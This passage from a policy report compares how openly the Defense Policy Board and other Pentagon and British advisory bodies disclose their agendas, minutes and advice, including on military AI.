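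Scott Amey of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, worries that some members may be there to gather information that would give their employers or clients a competitive advantage. Classified briefings on the Pentagon's fears and purchasing plans could be valuable to an investor on the board even if he never recommended a purchase.

The main safeguard is a federal conflict-of-interest law, 18 U.S.C. 208, which bars officials, including unpaid advisers of this kind, from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that affects their financial interests. Members report those interests to ethics officials on Form 450, which is not made public. Stanciuc suggests Andreessen might have to step aside so often that he would have little left to advise on.

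The opposite problem seems at least as likely. The term "particular matter" covers a contract with one drone maker or a rule aimed at drone makers as a group, but not broad policy choices that affect many different interests. The board's charter is mostly about broad policy, so a member with shares in drone companies could probably join a discussion of how US forces should modernize, even if those companies stood to gain.

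The Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic illustrates when Andreessen might have to recuse himself. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that the department wanted four leading AI companies to let the military use their models for "all lawful purposes", and that Anthropic insisted on keeping some limits. The Pentagon later designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. If Hegseth asked the board whether to lift the designation, Andreessen would probably have to stay out of the discussion because his firm has invested in OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors. He might be free to discuss the broader question of how much say any supplier should have over military uses of its products.

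The law also lets the official who appointed an advisory committee member waive the bar by certifying in writing that the need for that person's services outweighs the potential conflict. Unlike Form 450, the waiver is available to the public on request, although the agency may black out some details.

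## How the record compares with those of other advisory bodies

On 10 October 2018, the Federal Register published meeting notices for two Pentagon advisory committees. The Defense Policy Board had met the day before, and the Defense Innovation Board, created in 2016, was meeting that day. Both boards advised the Secretary of Defense under the same law, and both had technology on the agenda, but only the Innovation Board's notice mentioned AI.

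### Two agendas from October 2018

The Department of Defense scheduled a day of secret discussions for the Policy Board on the Space Force and "Innovation and the Industrial Base." One official was to describe threats to companies with security clearances, and another would cover technology transfers. Thomas Feddo, then at the Treasury and now a member of the board, would explain how the government screens foreign investment. James Faist, from the Pentagon's research and engineering office, was also on the agenda. Members were also to discuss a subgroup's report on space before briefing the Secretary.

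The agenda seems to be about keeping technology away from China, though the notice doesn't name China. AI could have come up under almost any item.

The Innovation Board's agenda is much more specific. According to the Federal Register's *Defense Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2018), members would meet in closed session for two hours in the morning to discuss AI and software with the Secretary, then AI principles and the Pentagon's new Joint AI Center with the chief information officer. The afternoon session, at a Johns Hopkins University auditorium, would be open to the public and livestreamed. Two outside researchers would speak on AI, members would deliberate on principles for its use in defense, and an official would then report on what the Pentagon had done with the board's earlier recommendations. Anyone who signed up could address the board for two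 minutes.

Officials closed the Policy Board's meeting for the whole day and the Innovation Board's for two hours. They cited the same exemption for both and said, in nearly the same words, that classified and unclassified material could not be separated. The Innovation Board's closure was shorter because the organizers had put the classified material in a separate session. They also told the public what that session was about, as they had in the spring, when the Defense Innovation Board's *Meeting Agenda for April 26, 2018* (2018) listed a classified half-hour briefing called "Catalyzing Innovations in Artificial Intelligence".

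The Innovation Board also gave late notice. Both boards' notices went on public display at 8:45 on the morning of 9 October, 45 minutes after the Policy Board's meeting began. That day was also the last to register for the Innovation Board's meeting or send comments on its agenda. Late notice therefore seems to be a general weakness of Pentagon committees rather than a sign that the Policy Board was hiding something.

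### From public hearings to Pentagon policy

The Innovation Board developed its AI principles largely in public. It held listening sessions in 2019, including at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford universities, and on 31 October 2019 its members voted that military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Secretary Mark Esper adopted all five principles in February 2020, with some changes. For example, the board's text called for a way to shut down systems that showed unintended escalatory behavior. The Pentagon kept the shutdown requirement but dropped the reference to escalation.

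A reader can compare the two texts line by line to see what the Pentagon accepted, and can also trace later changes in its commitment. Defense One's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026) reported that the AI strategy released in January 2026 does not mention the principles and instead directs officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services within 180 days. This omission does not repeal the principles, and a former senior official told Defense One that testing standards matter more than the policy around them. Outsiders can debate the significance of the omission only because the original advice is public.

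The Innovation Board also published what people said. In the transcript of its livestreamed meeting on 26 January 2024 (Defense Innovation Board, 2024), Mark Livingston, an official who worked on security clearances, urged the government to be "aggressive" about using AI in background investigations, while keeping people involved. The board also posted online the 77 written comments it received for the meeting. Members had two of their own studies to approve, including one on lowering barriers to innovation. Readers can therefore easily distinguish a guest's opinion from the board's advice, which is nearly impossible with the Policy Board.

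### The Defense Science Board

The Defense Science Board was about 70 years old when the Pentagon merged it with the Innovation Board in 2026. It is a better comparison for the Defense Policy Board in one respect, because it usually met in private and often dealt with classified information.

In October 2023 the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering asked it to study generative AI, software that produces text, images or other output in response to a prompt. The Department of Defense's *Terms of Reference* (2023) set out questions about which AI technologies suit military use, how the Pentagon can keep track of what companies are developing, what weaknesses the technology would bring into combat, and how the department can prevent unintended harm. The task force had at most 12 months from its start date, and the full board was to discuss the results in public unless an exemption applied.

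The study produced advice, but the public doesn't know what it was. The Defense Science Board's *DSB Reports* lists a final briefing dated February 2025, which only holders of a government access card can open, and the list has no public summary. The study's poster is free to download from the Science, Technology and Innovation Board's *DSB Photos / Artwork* page. The public therefore knows what the Pentagon asked, that the task force finished, and which catalog number to cite in a request for the document.

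The Science Board was more open about several subjects that the Policy Board also took up:

| Subject | Policy Board | Science Board |
|---|---|---|
| 5G networks | Meetings in March and June 2019; no public advice | Public summary, June 2019 |
| Attacks on critical infrastructure | Meeting in March 2024; no public advice | Public summary, August 2024 |
| Industrial base | Meetings in September 2023 and June 2024; only the types of recommendation are public, for June 2024 | Public final report, February 2025 |

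The infrastructure studies are the closest match. The Defense Science Board's *Department of Defense Dependencies on Critical Infrastructure* (2024) examines how far military installations depend on such infrastructure. Its eight-page summary is blunt. According to The Washington Times (2025), the task force warned of "potentially severe" delays in moving US forces and found that attacks on infrastructure would "doom" a short conflict. It also found that the Pentagon was aware of the problem but had not acted on it urgently. The Policy Board may have reached similar or different conclusions five months earlier.

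The Defense Science Board's *Future Cyber Warfighting Capabilities of the Department of Defense* (2024) is another public summary of a study in a highly classified field. The board concluded that the software and other tools US Cyber Command uses for its operations were "not a resilient, agile, future-facing warfighting architecture", as The Washington Times (2024) reported. The Pentagon cleared this criticism for release even though a foreign military would presumably welcome it.

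The Defense Science Board has published on subjects it discussed in closed meetings. The Federal Register's *Defense Science Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2023) announced classified briefings on two task forces' findings, one about digital engineering and the other about testing weapons. It named the members who would present the findings and scheduled a vote after each briefing. The board released final products on both subjects in 2024.

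The Pentagon's response to the Science Board's advice is harder to trace. The board's list has a column for official feedback only for 2009 to 2013. Of the 29 entries from those years, 14 name an office that responded. The Navy, for example, gave feedback on a 2012 report on autonomy.

### A business board, a commission and a British panel

The Defense Business Board, which advises the Secretary on management, is a useful comparison for judging the Policy Board's minutes. The Federal Register (2023) notice for its closed meeting of 2 and 3 August 2023 listed AI and machine learning among the topics of classified discussion. The Defense Business Board's *August 2* (2023) page provided the agenda, notice, presentation, minutes and waiver for late notice. The minutes summarize the AI briefing, which was closed to the public.

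A year later, the Federal Register's *Defense Business Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2024) announced that the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would discuss AI, cybersecurity and autonomous systems with the board, which advises on management. Since officials could announce that discussion publicly, the topic of autonomous systems itself can hardly be too secret to list on a Policy Board agenda.

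Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to study how the United States should use AI for national security. The commission at first met in private and maintained that the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires open meetings, did not apply to it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, sued in 2019. A federal judge ruled that December that the commission was subject to the Freedom of Information Act, and in June 2020 that it was also subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The commission then began to hold public meetings.

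The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Final Report* appeared online in March 2021. FedScoop's *In final report, commission makes plea for DOD to field AI fast* put its length at more than 700 pages. By then, Congress had written some of the commission's earlier recommendations into law. The commission had a large staff and a single subject, so it would be unreasonable to expect the Policy Board to match its output. The commission's meetings are a fairer comparison, and they became public only after a lawsuit.

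Britain's Ministry of Defence has an AI ethics panel that meets in private and is chaired by a senior official. Its members have included an engineer from the weapons maker BAE Systems and the head of Article 36, a group that campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons. According to the minutes of its sixth meeting, the ministry's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2023), the panel discussed three AI projects, including one on command and control. Members thought workshops with the project teams could guard against "ethics washing" in a way that checklists alone might not. They also warned that responsibility for risks could get lost when a project moved from developers to operational users.

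The minutes show what advice the ministry heard, but they do not attribute these points to individuals or describe how the systems work. They also record that officials had revised material from the previous meeting in response to the panel's feedback. At this meeting, the ministry agreed to publish future minutes and work toward a transparency report. A House of Lords committee was investigating AI in weapons at the time, and the chair noted the growing interest in the panel's work.

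The next table compares the six bodies on five points.

| Body | Subjects named in advance | Open sessions | Minutes that report what was said | Published advice | Traceable official response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Policy Board | Yes, usually late | None known | Barely | None known | No |
| Defense Innovation Board | Yes, sometimes late | Yes | Yes, including a full transcript | Yes | Yes, for the AI principles |
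| Defense Science Board | Yes, with planned votes | Rarely | Unclear | Often, at least in summary | For some reports from 2009 to 2013 |
| Defense Business Board | Yes, sometimes late | Yes, at some meetings | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| National Security Commission on AI | Yes, after the 2020 ruling | Yes, after the 2020 ruling | Unclear | Yes | Partly, through legislation |
| UK AI ethics panel | None known | None known | Yes, from 2023 | Only in minutes | Partly, in minutes |

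### Does secrecy explain the difference?

The Policy Board's thin record can be defended as unavoidable for some meetings, because the Board advises on war plans and foreign governments. Suppose that at the June 2023 meeting on Taiwan the members concluded that one ally would probably stay out of a war. Publishing that conclusion could embarrass the ally and encourage China.

A technical board can often remove the secret details and keep its recommendation. For example, it can say that the Pentagon should protect its power supplies without identifying the most vulnerable base. In regional strategy, the conclusion may be the secret, so a summary without it would be useless.

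But the Policy Board doesn't only discuss regional strategy. It also studied 5G, a commercial technology, and held a meeting on infrastructure, a subject on which the Science Board published eight pages. Secrecy may have justified withholding parts of the Policy Board's advice in both cases, but it is a poor explanation for withholding all of it.

The Business Board's minutes are also strong evidence against the classification defense. The two boards serve the same department under the same law, and the Business Board's AI briefing was on a list of classified discussions, yet someone still wrote a public summary of it. A briefing for management advisers probably contained fewer secrets than one about Taiwan, but that only justifies shorter minutes for the Taiwan meeting, not for every meeting.

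Secrecy does not explain why the Defense Policy Board has no public list of its studies, either. The Defense Science Board's list gives a title and date even for reports that readers can open only on the Pentagon's secret network or must contact the board about. A similar list for the Policy Board would show, without revealing the board's advice, whether it had ever completed a study of AI.

The Policy Board's missing reports may have more to do with money than secrecy. The board that replaced the Innovation and Science Boards has a budget of about $6.6 million a year before staff pay, roughly 74 times the Policy Board's. It can pay contractors to help with a study, while the Policy Board's members may have only an afternoon to agree on what to tell the Secretary. Minutes, however, cost little to produce, and the law requires them regardless of budget.

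The boards also have different audiences. The Science Board largely wrote reports for Congress and military leaders, according to Defense One, and a public summary helps reach people across a large bureaucracy. The Policy Board mainly needs to persuade a few officials who are often in the room. Its staff probably have little reason to write for outsiders, and I expect the habit of not doing so to persist even when the subject isn't especially secret.

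The Science Board had a much better record of publishing than the Policy Board, but the findings of its generative AI study are still restricted. If the Policy Board studied military AI, the Pentagon might well withhold the advice for good reasons. The comparison suggests only that the public should be able to learn that the study existed.

### The merged board

Secretary Pete Hegseth approved the merger of the Innovation and Science Boards on 29 January 2026. The Department of War's *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026) presented the merger as a way to get rid of "indecisive overlapping groups". The Department of War announced that the new board had 33 members after a second round of appointments. They include Christopher Miller, the former acting secretary.

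The Pentagon did not respond when Defense One asked whether the new board would meet in public. The Department of War's *Charter Science, Technology, and Innovation Board* (2026), filed on 25 February, requires the full board to discuss its subcommittees' recommendations in an open meeting unless an exemption applies. The Pentagon closed all three meetings that it announced on 13 April. The notices were for three-day meetings in May and June (Federal Register, 2026) and another in July (Federal Register, *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting*, 2026).

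All nine days were about whether to add a missile test site and Army base on Kwajalein Atoll, in the Marshall Islands, to the Pentagon's group of major test ranges. Officials again argued that they could not separate the secret material from the rest. But the Science, Technology and Innovation Board's *Current Efforts* (2026) page lists the history of the site's split funding and the upkeep of its infrastructure among the topics. The old Innovation Board might have discussed those two topics in an open afternoon session.

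None of the tasks on that page is specifically about AI. The closest are a study of how the Pentagon should organize software delivery and two standing subcommittees whose subjects include cyber systems and emerging technologies.

The merger has therefore narrowed the contrast with the Policy Board on open sessions, at least for these meetings, but not on advance notice. The Pentagon announced the three meetings 29, 71 and 92 days ahead, stated the question each time, and scheduled a vote on the finished product for the last day in July.
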